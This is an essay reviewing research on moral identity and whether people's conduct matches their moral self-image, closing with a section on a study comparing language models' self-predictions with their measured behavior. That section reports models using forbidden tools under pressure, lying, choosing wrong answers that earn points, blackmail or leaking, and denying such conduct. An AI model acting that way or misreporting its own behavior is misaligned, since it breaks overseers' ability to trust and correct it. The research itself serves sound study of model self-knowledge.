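*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 students. In the 19 laboratories that qualified for the main analysis, students who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* grids after listing the commandments than after listing books (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The results varied no more between laboratories than would be expected by chance, and the effect was not clearly larger where students were more religious.

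If the reminder worked only on some people, as a defender of the social-cognitive theory could argue, the effect would still show up in the average, even though these laboratories didn't measure centrality. For example, if the reminder reduced the claims of only half the students, an average reduction of at most 0.09 grids would mean a reduction of at most 0.18 grids in that half, about an eighth of the original effect. The average could hide a large effect only if the reminder made people with high centrality cheat more, which the theory doesn't predict.

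A better objection is that there may have been little cheating for a moral reminder to reduce. Students who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Verschuere and colleagues recommend that future studies use tasks that detect cheating unambiguously, and suggest trying reminders that aren't religious, such as an honor pledge.

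Writing a story about one's own moral traits is closer to an intervention on the self-image, since it makes people describe themselves as caring or honest. Its results are even less consistent. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, point out that the task made people more cooperative in Aquino and colleagues' experiment, made them give less to charity in a 2009 study by Sonya Sachdeva and others, and had no effect when Irene Blanken and others tried to replicate that study in 2014.

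So the evidence that activating moral identity improves conduct is weak. These experiments don't rule out the idea that a moral identity affects conduct only when it is in mind, because a two-minute writing task may be a poor way to bring it to mind. The prediction about centrality still needs to be tested in a large replication that measures centrality.

### Moral identity as a feedback loop

Describing oneself as generous might make a person less generous, and identity control theory offers an explanation. The sociologist Peter Burke developed the theory, and Jan Stets and Michael Carter applied it to moral identity. In this theory, a person is like a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

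The person's standard is how moral she takes herself to be. She also has a reading of how moral she is currently coming across, based on what she has just done and how others react. When the reading is above or below the standard, she feels uncomfortable and changes her behavior to bring it back to the standard.

A simple formula shows how this works. Let *s* be the standard, *r* the current reading, and *k* a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the person corrects. After her next act, the reading is

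*r* + *k* × (*s* − *r*)

Suppose the shopper's standard is 7 out of 10 and *k* is .5. If she keeps the ten dollars, her reading might fall to 5. The gap is then 2, so she does something good enough to raise her reading to 6, and another good deed raises it to 6.5. If she returns the money and the cashier praises her in front of the whole line, her reading might rise to 9. The gap is then −2, and she can pass up a chance to help, which takes her back to 8.

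This predicts that people should behave better after a lapse, to repair their moral self-image, and should relax and behave less well after a good deed or praise. The second prediction, called moral licensing, is surprising because a theory based on self-consistency, or Bem's self-perception theory, would normally predict that one good deed leads to another.

The theory is less definite about people with a central moral identity. If centrality makes people correct more strongly (a higher *k*), they should repair more and relax more. If it goes with a higher standard (a higher *s*), they should repair more but relax less. With a standard of 9, for example, the shopper would have no reason to relax after the cashier's praise.

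Writing about her own generosity could raise a person's reading of how moral she is, which would make her relax. It could also bring the standard to mind if she hadn't been thinking about morality, which would make her behave better. Researchers have found both effects with the trait stories, and the theory allows both, so those results can't count strongly for or against it. Experiments on what people do after an actual lapse or good deed are more useful for testing it.

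### Repair after a lapse

In three studies, Mulder and Aquino (2013), in *The role of moral identity in the aftermath of dishonesty*, found that people who had just behaved badly were more likely to make up for it if they had a strong moral identity. According to Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, the bad behavior included lying in a game and benefiting at someone else's expense, and people made up for it by being honest later or giving to charity.

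The gifts to charity most strongly suggest that a moral self-image can influence conduct even in people who have just acted against it. Someone who felt sorry only for the person she had cheated would want to compensate that person. A gift to charity doesn't do that, but it does restore her view of herself.

However, people with high scores might also be more prone to guilt in general, and that guilt could lead them to make amends even if their self-image played no part.

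Repair also makes single acts harder to interpret. Someone who saw the shopper only keep the money would conclude that her moral identity doesn't affect what she does, while someone who saw her only the next day, when she gives twenty dollars to a food bank, might think she is unusually generous.

She could also close the gap without behaving better, by deciding that what she did was not so bad, perhaps because the shop overcharges everyone or the cashier won't have to pay. The reading then matches the standard again, and she has no reason to make amends.

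Mulder and van Dijk tested how such excuses affect later conduct. In their first experiment, 373 people imagined a business trip on which they had paid €10 as their share of a €40 restaurant bill. Some imagined claiming €10 from their employer, and others the full €40. Each person then wrote the best argument they could that claiming the whole bill was acceptable, or that it was not. Finally, they imagined a similar dinner on another trip and rated how inclined they were to claim for everyone's food.

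People who had argued that overclaiming was acceptable were 1.1 points more inclined to do it, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who had argued against it. The experiment had no group that wrote about something else, so some of this difference may have arisen because arguing against overclaiming made people less inclined to do it. Moral identity did not significantly predict how inclined people were to overclaim.

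From three experiments, Mulder and van Dijk conclude that justifying a bad act leads people to continue or escalate it, and more so when their moral identity is weak. In the first experiment, the difference by moral identity fell just short of statistical significance. They think people who care about morality are less easily convinced by their own excuses. Similarly, in an earlier study by Aquino and others, American students who accepted justifications for soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib felt less bad about it, but only if their moral identity was weak.

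This would make a central moral identity valuable in a way that correlations with single acts miss. Its main effect might be to stop one lapse from turning into a habit, even if it does little to prevent a first lapse, especially a minor one. Mulder and van Dijk give the example of a cashier who hands over too much change, and suggest that many people with a strong moral identity have probably kept the extra money. But the first experiment measured only what people said they would do in an imagined situation, so the idea needs testing on real expense claims or something similar.

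### Recalling good deeds

Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, tried to explain why good deeds sometimes lead to more good deeds and sometimes to fewer. They asked people to recall moral or immoral things they had done, either in the past week or more than a year ago. When the acts were recent, people compensated, so those who recalled a good deed were less helpful than those who recalled a bad one. When the acts were distant, people acted consistently with them, so those who recalled a good deed were more helpful.

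Conway and Peetz think this is because people remember recent acts concretely and distant ones abstractly. "I drove my neighbor to the hospital on Tuesday" sounds like a duty completed, while "I'm someone who looks after my neighbors" sounds like a commitment. In a further study, they asked people to think about their acts either concretely or abstractly and found the same pattern in how much of their own money people were willing to donate. In the feedback loop, the concrete memory changes the reading, while the abstract one brings the standard to mind. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the field, also concludes that people are more consistent when they connect what they did to their values.

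This explanation has not replicated well. Ferguson and colleagues report that in 2020 Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay repeated the task of recalling recent acts and found the opposite effect, with people who recalled a good deed donating more than those who recalled a bad or neutral one. FORRT's *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a registered replication by Martuza and Kim (2024) as failed. The replication found no compensation, only consistency after good deeds.

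These later results agree with an older experiment. In *Doing Good Leads to More Good*, Young, Chakroff and Tom (2012) had people recall good deeds, bad deeds or recent conversations. Those who recalled good deeds gave almost twice as much to charity as either other group.

If people give less after recalling a good deed than after recalling a bad one, the good deed may have made them relax, or the bad one may have made them feel they had something to make up for. Researchers need a neutral group, such as the one that recalled conversations, to separate these explanations. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, note that an earlier meta-analysis found larger licensing effects when researchers compared good deeds with bad ones than when they used a neutral comparison. Some of the apparent licensing may therefore have come from people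 trying to make up for bad deeds.

### How strong the evidence for moral licensing is

In studies from 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave people the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those who rejected them were later more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. Many similar findings followed. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found that people behaved, on average, .31 standard deviations worse after a good deed.

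That average is probably too high. The studies had about 81 participants each. If the true effect were .31, a study of that size would detect it less than a third of the time, and mostly when chance had made the effect look larger than it was. If researchers publish the studies that detect an effect and not the ones that fail to, the published average exaggerates the effect. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

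Kuper and Bott reanalyzed the data from a later meta-analysis, which had estimated the effect at .32. They first corrected some mistakes. Both meta-analyses had counted three of Blanken's own replication studies as evidence for licensing, although their effects went in the opposite direction, and the 2015 one had made the same error with Young and colleagues' experiment. After these and other changes, the average effect was .27.

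They then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first method fits a line showing how the effect changes with a study's precision, then extends the line to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It gave an effect of −.05, or no licensing. The second estimates how much less likely researchers are to publish nonsignificant results and adjusts for the missing ones. It gave .18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

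Large studies suggest a similar range of effect sizes. Two sets of replications, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no moral licensing. A replication of Monin and Miller's experiment with 3,134 people found it, but the effect size was .15, compared with .87 in the original.

Corrections for publication bias can't fix how researchers chose which studies to include. Ferguson and colleagues point out that both earlier meta-analyses included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing, and left out experiments with the same design whose authors expected consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds, which gave them 217 results on what people do after a good act and 132 on what they do after a bad one. The table compares the feedback loop's predictions with the effects they found to be reliable, in standard deviations.

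| First act | Later conduct the researchers measured | Prediction of the feedback loop | Reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad acts, such as cheating | More of them | More of them (.25) |
| Good | Good acts, such as donating | Fewer of them | None, except *more* of them after a small request for help (.44) |
| Bad | Good acts | More of them | More of them (.27) |
| Bad | Bad acts | Fewer of them | None |

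The feedback loop correctly predicts two of the four cases. People do more good after a bad act, which supports repair, and more bad after a good act, which supports relaxation. But they don't reliably do less good after a good act, or less bad after a bad one. A person who only wanted to bring her view of how moral she is back to her standard could do more of one kind of act or less of the other, and giving less is often easier. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern.

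The strongest effect in the table is evidence against the loop. It comes from "foot-in-the-door" studies, in which someone agrees to a small favor, such as signing a petition for a charity, and then gets a request for a larger one. Self-perception theory explains well why she becomes more likely to agree to the second request, since the first favor may lead her to see herself as a helpful person. But she may also agree because it is awkward to say no right after saying yes, which requires no change in her self-image.

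Relaxation can also happen without a feedback loop. In the self-signaling model, someone who is already convinced she is good has less to gain from proving it again. Reputation could also play a part. Ferguson and colleagues cite studies in which licensing depended on whether people did the good act, or the later one, in public. Someone who has just rejected a sexist remark in front of colleagues may expect them to judge her next decision more kindly, even if her view of herself hasn't changed.

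The evidence that people try to make up for earlier moral lapses is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they relax their standards after acting well. This second effect, called licensing, may well exist, but its average size is probably below .2 and may be close to zero in many situations. People have little reason to worry that praising a child's honesty will make her dishonest.

### When a strong moral identity redirects conduct

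In the studies above, researchers decided which acts counted as moral, but a moral identity motivates people to do what they themselves think is right. Scott Reynolds and Tara Ceranic examined this in *The Effects of Moral Judgment and Moral Identity on Moral Behavior* (2007). Where people broadly agreed about what was right, moral identity predicted conduct in the usual way. Where they didn't, it pushed people further toward whatever they already thought was right.

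For example, an employee might ask to leave early every day to look after his father, although company rules forbid it. One manager judges acts by their consequences and thinks she should say yes. Another thinks rules must apply equally to everyone, so he thinks he should say no. If neither cares much about being moral, they might both do whatever is less trouble. If both have a strong moral identity, the first manager will fight for the exception, and the second will refuse it even though he likes the employee.

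A researcher who counts granting the request as the moral choice would find that moral identity improves one manager's conduct and worsens the other's. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of manager, the two effects would cancel out, and moral identity would seem to have no influence even though it strongly influenced everyone. This is a reason not to treat every weak correlation as a sign that people's moral self-image has little effect on their conduct. It explains less about helping and cheating, where most people agree on what is right and the correlations are still modest.

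The finding fits Blasi's theory, in which moral identity leads people to act on their moral judgments but does not change those judgments. It also means that the benefit of strengthening someone's moral identity depends on how good her existing judgments are. A person who is sure that a group deserves harsh treatment may treat its members more harshly if being moral matters more to her.

In *I'm Moral, but I Won't Help You* (2014), Saerom Lee, Karen Page Winterich and William Ross report four studies of charitable donations to people who were or were not responsible for their own misfortune. People with a stronger moral identity gave more to recipients who were not to blame, because they felt more empathy, but less to those who were, because they thought helping them would be unjust.

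Two of the nine traits in Aquino and Reed's questionnaire, "compassionate" and "fair", can conflict when someone is deciding whether to help a man who gambled away his rent. She can be compassionate by giving him money, or fair, as she sees it, by saving the money for a family whose house burned down. Whether her refusal is a moral failure depends on which trait should take priority, which a questionnaire score can't determine.

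Lee and colleagues also reversed the effect by reminding donors of their own past wrongdoing. These donors gave more to recipients who were to blame, especially if the donors had a strong moral identity. Under the feedback loop account, this giving would be repair. Lee and colleagues instead argue that thinking about their own failings made donors feel more empathy for someone else who had made a mistake.

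## Why some people match their moral self-image better than others

Moral identity scores predict conduct only modestly on average, but that average includes both people who act much as they say they do and people who don't. To explain the difference, we first need to know whether people's moral conduct is steady. If someone's honesty depends mostly on the situation she is in, "I'm an honest person" doesn't describe a lasting trait.

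### Whether moral conduct is stable

Doubts about whether people have a consistent moral character go back to 1928, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested children's honesty in different settings. Helzer, Furr and colleagues recount in *Agreement on the perception of moral character* that children who cheated on a test were more likely to cheat at a game, but the link was modest at best. Some philosophers later cited such findings as evidence against moral character, including John Doris, who wrote in 2002 that "people typically lack character".

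Doris later helped study the question outside the laboratory. In *Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015), 186 adults wore a small recorder over one or two weekends. It switched on for up to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes. Participants knew that researchers would code their everyday behavior, but nobody mentioned moral behavior in particular. Three coders listened to each recording in which the participant spoke and checked it for 14 behaviors, such as apologizing, offering help, showing sympathy, criticizing and bragging.

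Two groups wore the recorder on two separate weekends. Among 11 women with arthritis, whose weekends were four weeks apart, the correlation between a moral behavior on the first weekend and the same behavior on the second averaged .47. Among 73 healthy adults, whose weekends were about ten weeks apart, it averaged .52. The correlations for neutral speech habits, such as how often people used articles and prepositions, averaged .26 and .45, so moral behavior was at least as stable as those speech habits.

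Among the 73 healthy adults, the correlation varied widely by behavior, from .84 for apologizing and .83 for offering help to .05 for expressing gratitude and .01 for bragging. People in this group apologized in 2.5% of their recordings on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so a few of them must have apologized very often. A few such people can produce a high correlation by themselves. Bragging was so rare that its stability is hard to measure. The low correlation for gratitude is harder to explain, because gratitude was more common and the coders agreed well about it. Perhaps how often people say thank you depends mostly on what others have just done for them.

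People's situations could also explain some of the stability. A man who lives with his sick mother has more chances to offer help on both weekends than a man who lives alone. Bollich and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. They also couldn't hear cheating or most other dishonesty, and some of the behaviors they coded, such as optimism and complaining, are only loosely related to morality.

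Stability over time is also different from consistency across kinds of conduct. The 14 behaviors correlated only weakly, at .26 on average ignoring sign, so someone who often offers help may also criticize people a lot. Hartshorne and May found something similar in children. These weak correlations suggest that a specific self-image, such as "I help people when they need it", is more likely to be accurate than a general one, such as "I'm a moral person".

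Experience-sampling studies, in which people answer questions repeatedly in daily life, have also found that moral behavior is consistent across many occasions. These studies can cover more kinds of conduct than a recorder can, but they depend on what people are willing to report.

### What friends and relatives can confirm

If conduct is fairly stable, people who know someone well should be able to judge whether that person's self-image is accurate. Helzer and colleagues asked students and members of the public to rate themselves on 41 statements about fairness, honesty, compassion, self-restraint and morality in general. Informants, who were friends, relatives and coworkers, rated them on the same statements. The final sample had 173 participants and 493 informants. Participants' overall ratings of their own character correlated .36 with an informant's, and two informants' ratings of the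 same participant correlated .24.

A rough calculation shows what these figures could mean. Suppose that the ratings agree only because they all reflect one thing about the person, and that the raters' errors are unrelated. The correlation between two informants (.24) is then the square of each informant's correlation with that one thing, which is therefore about .49. Dividing the correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings (.36) by .49 gives the self-rating's correlation with it, about .73. On these assumptions, people's self-ratings reflect it considerably better than any one friend's ratings do.

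However, friends may share a person's view of her own morality even when that view doesn't reflect her conduct. A woman who often tells the story of how she owned up to a serious mistake gives her friends the same picture of herself that she has. They would agree that she is honest even if she had hidden every other mistake.

Helzer and colleagues reply that if agreement came from self-presentation, it would be strongest on desirable traits, because people mostly show those off. Agreement was weaker on the more desirable traits. This reply is not convincing, because the paper also explains that desirability can raise everyone's ratings, which leaves fewer differences to agree about. Agreement on desirable traits could then be weak even if informants were only repeating what they had heard. The researchers better address another worry, that friends who like someone rate her highly on everything.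 Agreement barely changed when they controlled for how much the informants liked the person.

Agreement also depended on the trait. People and their informants agreed most about self-restraint (.42) and much less about compassion (.15). Two informants judging the same person's honesty hardly agreed at all (.09). Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) point out in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* that honesty is hard to judge from outside because an observer has to know the truth and also notice that the person is misrepresenting it. A friend can see that someone never has a second drink but may never find out about her lies.

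Informants are biased too. People tend to nominate friends who think well of them, and Sun and Schwitzgebel cite research in which informants' ratings were even more favorable than self-ratings. They also cite a finding that informants judge a person more accurately when they know her well and less accurately when they like her. This is a problem for researchers because the people who know someone best usually like her.

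*Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (Bollich, 2016), a dissertation, provides the most direct check on whether self-reports that agree with peers' reports are also accurate. In it, 216 students and 982 of their peers reported on the students' everyday moral behavior, and the students wore a recorder for several days. The students' and peers' reports agreed moderately, but neither corresponded well with the recordings.

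A few days of recordings are a small sample, so even perfectly accurate reports would not match them exactly. But if these recordings were about as stable as those of the 73 healthy adults, accurate reports could still have correlated with them at around .7 (the square root of .52). The poor match suggests that a person and her friends can agree on a view of her character that has little to do with how she treats others from day to day. They could still be right about her honesty with money, which a recorder can't pick up.

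### Coworkers' reports and prisoners' self-ratings

Coworkers see conduct that friends may not, such as how someone treats customers. In *Moral Character in the Workplace*, Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,514 American employees over three months. The employees filled in Aquino and Reed's scale along with many other questionnaires. Each week, they also reported how often they had done harmful things at work, such as being rude to customers or taking supplies home without permission, and helpful things, such as mentoring colleagues. For 341 of the employees, a coworker also reported on the employee's behavior over the past month.

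The table shows how the two dimensions of moral identity related to these reports.

| Conduct at work | Internalization | Symbolization |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts, employee's own report | −.17 | −.07 |
| Harmful acts, coworker's report | −.14 | −.03 |
| Helpful acts, employee's own report | .08 | .11 |
| Helpful acts, coworker's report | .25 | .14 |

These figures are Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually smaller than the *r* most studies report. Ignoring ties, a value of .25 means that in about 62% of pairs of employees, the one with the higher internalization score was also the more helpful one.

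Internalization was more closely related to coworkers' reports of helping than to people's own reports. The opposite would be expected if people with high internalization scores were simply flattering themselves, so this is some of the better evidence that the private dimension reflects conduct in ordinary life. Symbolization was less closely related to coworkers' reports of helping, although it is the public dimension and helping at work is easy to see.

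However, the employees chose these coworkers, so the coworkers were not a neutral audience. An employee who takes morality seriously might nominate a colleague she has helped a great deal. Fewer than a quarter of the employees had a coworker who took part.

Coworkers also miss most of the harmful acts that people hide. Cohen and colleagues divided the employees into three groups by their answers to all the character questionnaires. The lowest-scoring group admitted to more harmful acts in one week than their coworkers noticed in a month. For this kind of conduct, anonymous self-reports are probably more complete than coworkers' reports.

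A criminal conviction is an outside record of conduct that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. In *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) asked prisoners to compare themselves with other people on traits such as kindness, honesty and generosity. *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the 85 participants were in a prison in South East England, mostly for violence and robbery, and answered anonymously. They rated themselves above the average member of the community on eight of nine traits, and about average on the ninth, being law-abiding.

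The prisoners' self-ratings for law-abidingness clearly don't match their conduct. A conviction is weaker evidence about the other traits, since a man who robs strangers may be generous to his family. Still, it is hard to believe that these prisoners were more honest and trustworthy as a group than the public. Most people rate themselves above average, and the researchers did not collect self-ratings from people outside prison, so the study doesn't show that prisoners judge themselves less accurately than other people do. It also measured how moral the prisoners thought they were, not how central being moral was to their identity.

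### Why centrality and consistency are different

A person is consistent, as the term is used here, when her conduct matches how she sees herself. Consistency can be completely unrelated to how central morality is to a person's identity, as an invented example shows. Four people each face ten chances to gain something by lying. Beforehand, they answer the internalization questions and predict how often they will be honest.

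| | Internalization (out of 5) | Predicts being honest | Is honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4.8 | 9 times | 9 times | 0 |
| Paul | 4.8 | 9 times | 5 times | −4 |
| Nadia | 3.2 | 5 times | 5 times | 0 |
| Omar | 3.2 | 5 times | 9 times | +4 |

Ruth and Paul have equally central moral identities, but only Ruth acts as she expected to. Nadia matches her self-image as well as Ruth does. She lies half the time, but she doesn't care very much about honesty or claim to be especially honest, so anyone who asked her would know what to expect. Omar behaves as well as Ruth but matches his self-image no better than Paul does.

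Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest several reasons why people like Omar might exist. Someone with high standards may judge herself harshly for lapses that others wouldn't notice, and humility may keep her from praising herself, while someone with low standards may easily meet them and feel satisfied. If this is common, self-ratings will sometimes rank the less moral of two people higher.

The correlation between predicted and actual honesty in this group is exactly zero, even though two of the four people predicted their conduct perfectly. If all four had been honest exactly four fewer times than they predicted, the correlation would be 1, even though nobody would have matched their self-image. A correlation measures whether people who claim more also do more, not how many people live up to what they claim.

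To measure how well people's conduct matches their moral self-image, researchers need both on the same scale. Aquino and Reed's questionnaire doesn't allow this, because an internalization score of 4.8 doesn't correspond to any number of honest acts. Helzer and colleagues came closer by checking, for each person, whether the person and their informants saw the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, such as high compassion with poor self-restraint. These patterns correlated .73 on average, but much of that reflected the pattern of a typical person, and the average fell to .32 once the researchers removed it. This still measures agreement between two opinions, and an informant's opinion is only a substitute for conduct.

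People can also become more consistent without behaving any better. Paul could start lying less, or he could admit that he is honest only about half the time. Either would close the gap between his self-image and his conduct.

### Traits that might explain who is consistent

Psychologists have proposed several traits that might separate Ruth from Paul. To explain consistency, a trait has to affect how closely conduct follows self-image, not just make people behave better in general. A trait that made everyone honest two more times out of ten would bring Paul closer to his self-image but take Nadia further from hers.

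*Self-monitoring*, the degree to which people adjust what they say and do to suit the company they are in, fits this requirement best in theory. The psychologist Mark Snyder introduced the idea in 1974, along with a questionnaire to measure it. High self-monitors look to the situation for guidance, while low self-monitors rely more on their own attitudes. In research on attitudes, the stated views of low self-monitors have tended to predict their behavior better than those of high self-monitors. The same might be true of moral self-image, in which case Ruth would be a low self-monitor and Paul a high one.

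The questionnaire's main weakness is that it combines several things, including sociability, acting ability and concern about other people's opinions. Only the last is obviously connected to Paul's lapses. A sociable person who acts well may be scrupulously honest about money. Adapting to the people around you can also improve your conduct, if they are honest.

Barry Schlenker, a social psychologist, studied people's commitment to their principles more directly. He distinguished a *principled* ideology, the view that people should keep to their moral principles even when they lose something by it, from an *expedient* one, the view that they may bend their principles when enough is at stake. His Integrity Scale measures where people fall between the two. People with more principled scores also reported more helping and less lying and cheating.

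This evidence has the same problem as Tissot and colleagues' comparison of moral identity questionnaires, because the same people answered two very similar sets of questions. An expedient person can also be consistent. If Nadia openly says that she lies when it benefits her, her conduct fits her self-image as well as Ruth's fits hers.

People's motives for being moral might also matter, and value ratings don't measure them. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that someone who follows rules to avoid punishment will cheat when she expects to get away with it, while someone who cares about fairness will be more reliably honest. People with external motives, such as avoiding punishment, should therefore match their self-image when others are watching but fall short of it in private.

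Researchers can ask people directly about whether they care about being moral or mostly about appearing moral. One personality questionnaire asks people whether they would steal a million dollars if they were certain of never getting caught. But the answers are accurate only if people know their own motives and are willing to admit them, and someone who cares mostly about appearances has a reason to hide it. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which fairness scores on the same questionnaire were .86 standard deviations higher when people completed it for a job application than when they completed it for research.

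Other people may sincerely want to be honest but give in to temptation. Cohen and colleagues measured self-control in the second of the two workplace samples, using statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation". Self-control correlated with harmful acts reported by coworkers at −.26, compared with −.14 for internalization, but the self-control figure comes from only 121 people.

They also measured proneness to guilt, partly with a question about the shopper's situation, which asks how likely people would be to feel uncomfortable about keeping extra change that a salesclerk hadn't noticed. According to their coworkers, people who were more prone to guilt did fewer harmful things (−.19) and more helpful ones (.22). These results make it plausible that Paul lacks self-control or doesn't feel guilty enough to stop. But they only show that people with these traits behave better, not that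 they match their self-image more closely.

### Redescribing the act

Paul may also believe he has matched his self-image. *Moral disengagement* is the habit of describing a wrong so that it seems acceptable. A man who takes a drill from work and tells himself he is borrowing it can still think of himself as honest. One of the eight statements in the questionnaire Cohen and colleagues used is about this kind of "borrowing", and another is about people who supposedly have no feelings to hurt.

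In their third study, a survey of American adults, moral disengagement correlated .51 with approval of unethical negotiating tactics, such as lying and bribery, but only .13 with delinquency, which included stealing, vandalism and cheating at school. The stronger correlation is unsurprising, since both measures cover what people find acceptable. The correlation with delinquency may underestimate the link with conduct, because the participants were 56 on average and some of the questions covered things they might have done decades earlier, when they may have thought differently.

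These correlations don't test whether disengagement weakens the link between moral identity and conduct. The 2007 Abu Ghraib study by Aquino and others came closer because it looked at disengagement and moral identity together. It found that excuses went with milder feelings only when moral identity was weak. However, it measured students' feelings about what soldiers had done, so it can't show that people with a strong moral identity would have refused to take part.

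Prisoners show more clearly how people protect a good self-image despite a bad record. Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues surveyed 85 men in two British prisons, most of them convicted of sexual offenses, for *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (2020). The men saw their own crimes as less planned, less typical of them and less likely to recur than the average prisoner's. They also named their worst trait and compared themselves on it with a typical member of the community. Those who rated themselves more favorably tended to be in greater denial about their crimes and to think they had improved more since committing them.

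The men were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether denial produces a favorable self-image or a favorable self-image makes a crime harder to accept. Some of the men may also have been right that they had improved. Someone who committed a crime at 22 and is still in prison at 40 may have become a different person, and his self-image could then match his current behavior even if it doesn't match his criminal record.

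## What language models say about their conduct and what they do

A language model asked whether it is honest will probably say yes. It can give this answer without any record of its conduct, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI assistants as honest and helpful. Similarly, a new employee can recite her company's values on her first morning. She may turn out to live by them, but her answer isn't based on anything she has done there.

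A generic description is easy to mistake for self-knowledge. If most assistants behave alike, a description of assistants in general will fit each of them fairly well, and a model's self-description will correlate with its conduct. To find out whether the self-description reflects the model's own conduct, researchers have to compare it with predictions that use no information about that model.

### Asking models to predict their own behavior

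Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did certain things in different situations, then asked the models to predict those rates. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested each leading model with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted the two versions separately, making twelve entries.

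The researchers used nine behavioral evaluations, which are standardized tests of what a model does. In one, a model answers multiple-choice questions and a user then insists that a different option is correct. They counted how often the model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject. They also described this situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

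They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. Suppose a model gives up 60% of its correct answers in law, 40% in history and 10% in mathematics. If it predicts 30%, 20% and 5%, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is too low. If it predicts 0% for all three, it hasn't distinguished between the subjects, and they counted this as a correlation of zero.

The table shows the average correlation with models' actual behavior on each test. In the first column of figures, models saw only a description of the situation. In the next two, they saw the exact questions or scenarios the researchers used to measure behavior. The last column uses only what the other models did, not any model's predictions.

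| What the test measures | Model asked about itself, description only | Model asked about itself, exact items | Model asked about AI agents in general, exact items | Average behavior of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | −.11 | .26 | .26 | .31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | .00 | .06 | .43 | .46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | .06 | .43 | .40 | .83 |
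| Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | .03 | .37 | .43 | .67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | .02 | .29 | .38 | .89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer | .01 | .11 | −.09 | −.09 |
| Passing that customer to a human agent | .08 | .22 | .02 | .38 |
| Lying under pressure | .08 | .20 | .37 | .73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | .19 | .18 | .27 | .30 |
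| **Average across models and tests** | **.04** | **.24** | **.28** | **.53** |

The models' predictions from a description alone barely correlated with their conduct, at .04 on average. One reason is that the models flatly denied they would do things they did. On the test with forbidden tools, for example, they said they would never use one, but those that sometimes did used one about 40% of the time on average.

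The correlation rose to .24 when the models saw the exact items. Because chance affects the measured rates, even a perfect predictor could not have reached 1, but the typical result was still only 27% of what one could have achieved. The models gave much the same predictions when the researchers repeated the questions, so unstable answers don't explain the shortfall.

### Whether the answers are about the model itself

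When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do, the answers predicted each model's behavior just as well (a correlation of .28) as the models' answers about themselves (.24). The difference could easily be due to chance. The .24 correlation therefore may not reflect self-knowledge.

This control matters because a model can predict its own behavior correctly without self-knowledge. A student who expects to doubt her answers more in philosophy than in arithmetic will probably be right, but the same prediction would probably be right for most students. Her prediction shows self-knowledge only if it fits her better than it fits her classmates.

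The study tested this by comparing each model's answers about itself with every model's behavior. The answers correlated .27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and .25 with the behavior of other models. The difference is only .02, so a developer could predict a model's behavior almost as well from another model's self-description as from its own.

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (.35 against .24). Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which cancels out errors in individual answers. The comparison between .27 and .25 is fairer because it uses one model's answers at a time.

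The best prediction, at .53, came from the average behavior of the other models, without using any model's self-reports. This shows how much of a model's conduct it shares with others. Blandfort and Pawar use the figure to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. They don't require a model's self-predictions to beat .53, because a model could know what is unusual about itself and still predict less well overall.

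On the exam questions, only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's results was specific to that model. Most models score low on the same subjects, so even a model that predicted its own results very well could hardly improve on a prediction for a typical model. For breaking the airline's rules, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Self-predictions had much more room to improve on a generic prediction there, yet they correlated only .11 with the models' behavior.

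That failure is more informative, but there is less evidence for it. The test set covered only seven kinds of airline situation, and the models saw only the start of a long exchange with a customer. Even a person who knows herself well might struggle to predict how she would act after an hour of pressure.

The models may still have some self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the behavior that models share, predictions based on the exact test items still correlated weakly (.12) with the remaining differences between models, mostly on the tests of demographic bias and of giving up correct answers. Some of this correlation may come from reading the items well, which would help in predicting any model's behavior.

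The researchers also gave each model a record of how it had behaved in other situations. A model's predictions of its own behavior then correlated .19 with what it did, while a different model's predictions from the same record correlated .28. So the useful information was in the record, and a model had no special advantage in interpreting its own.

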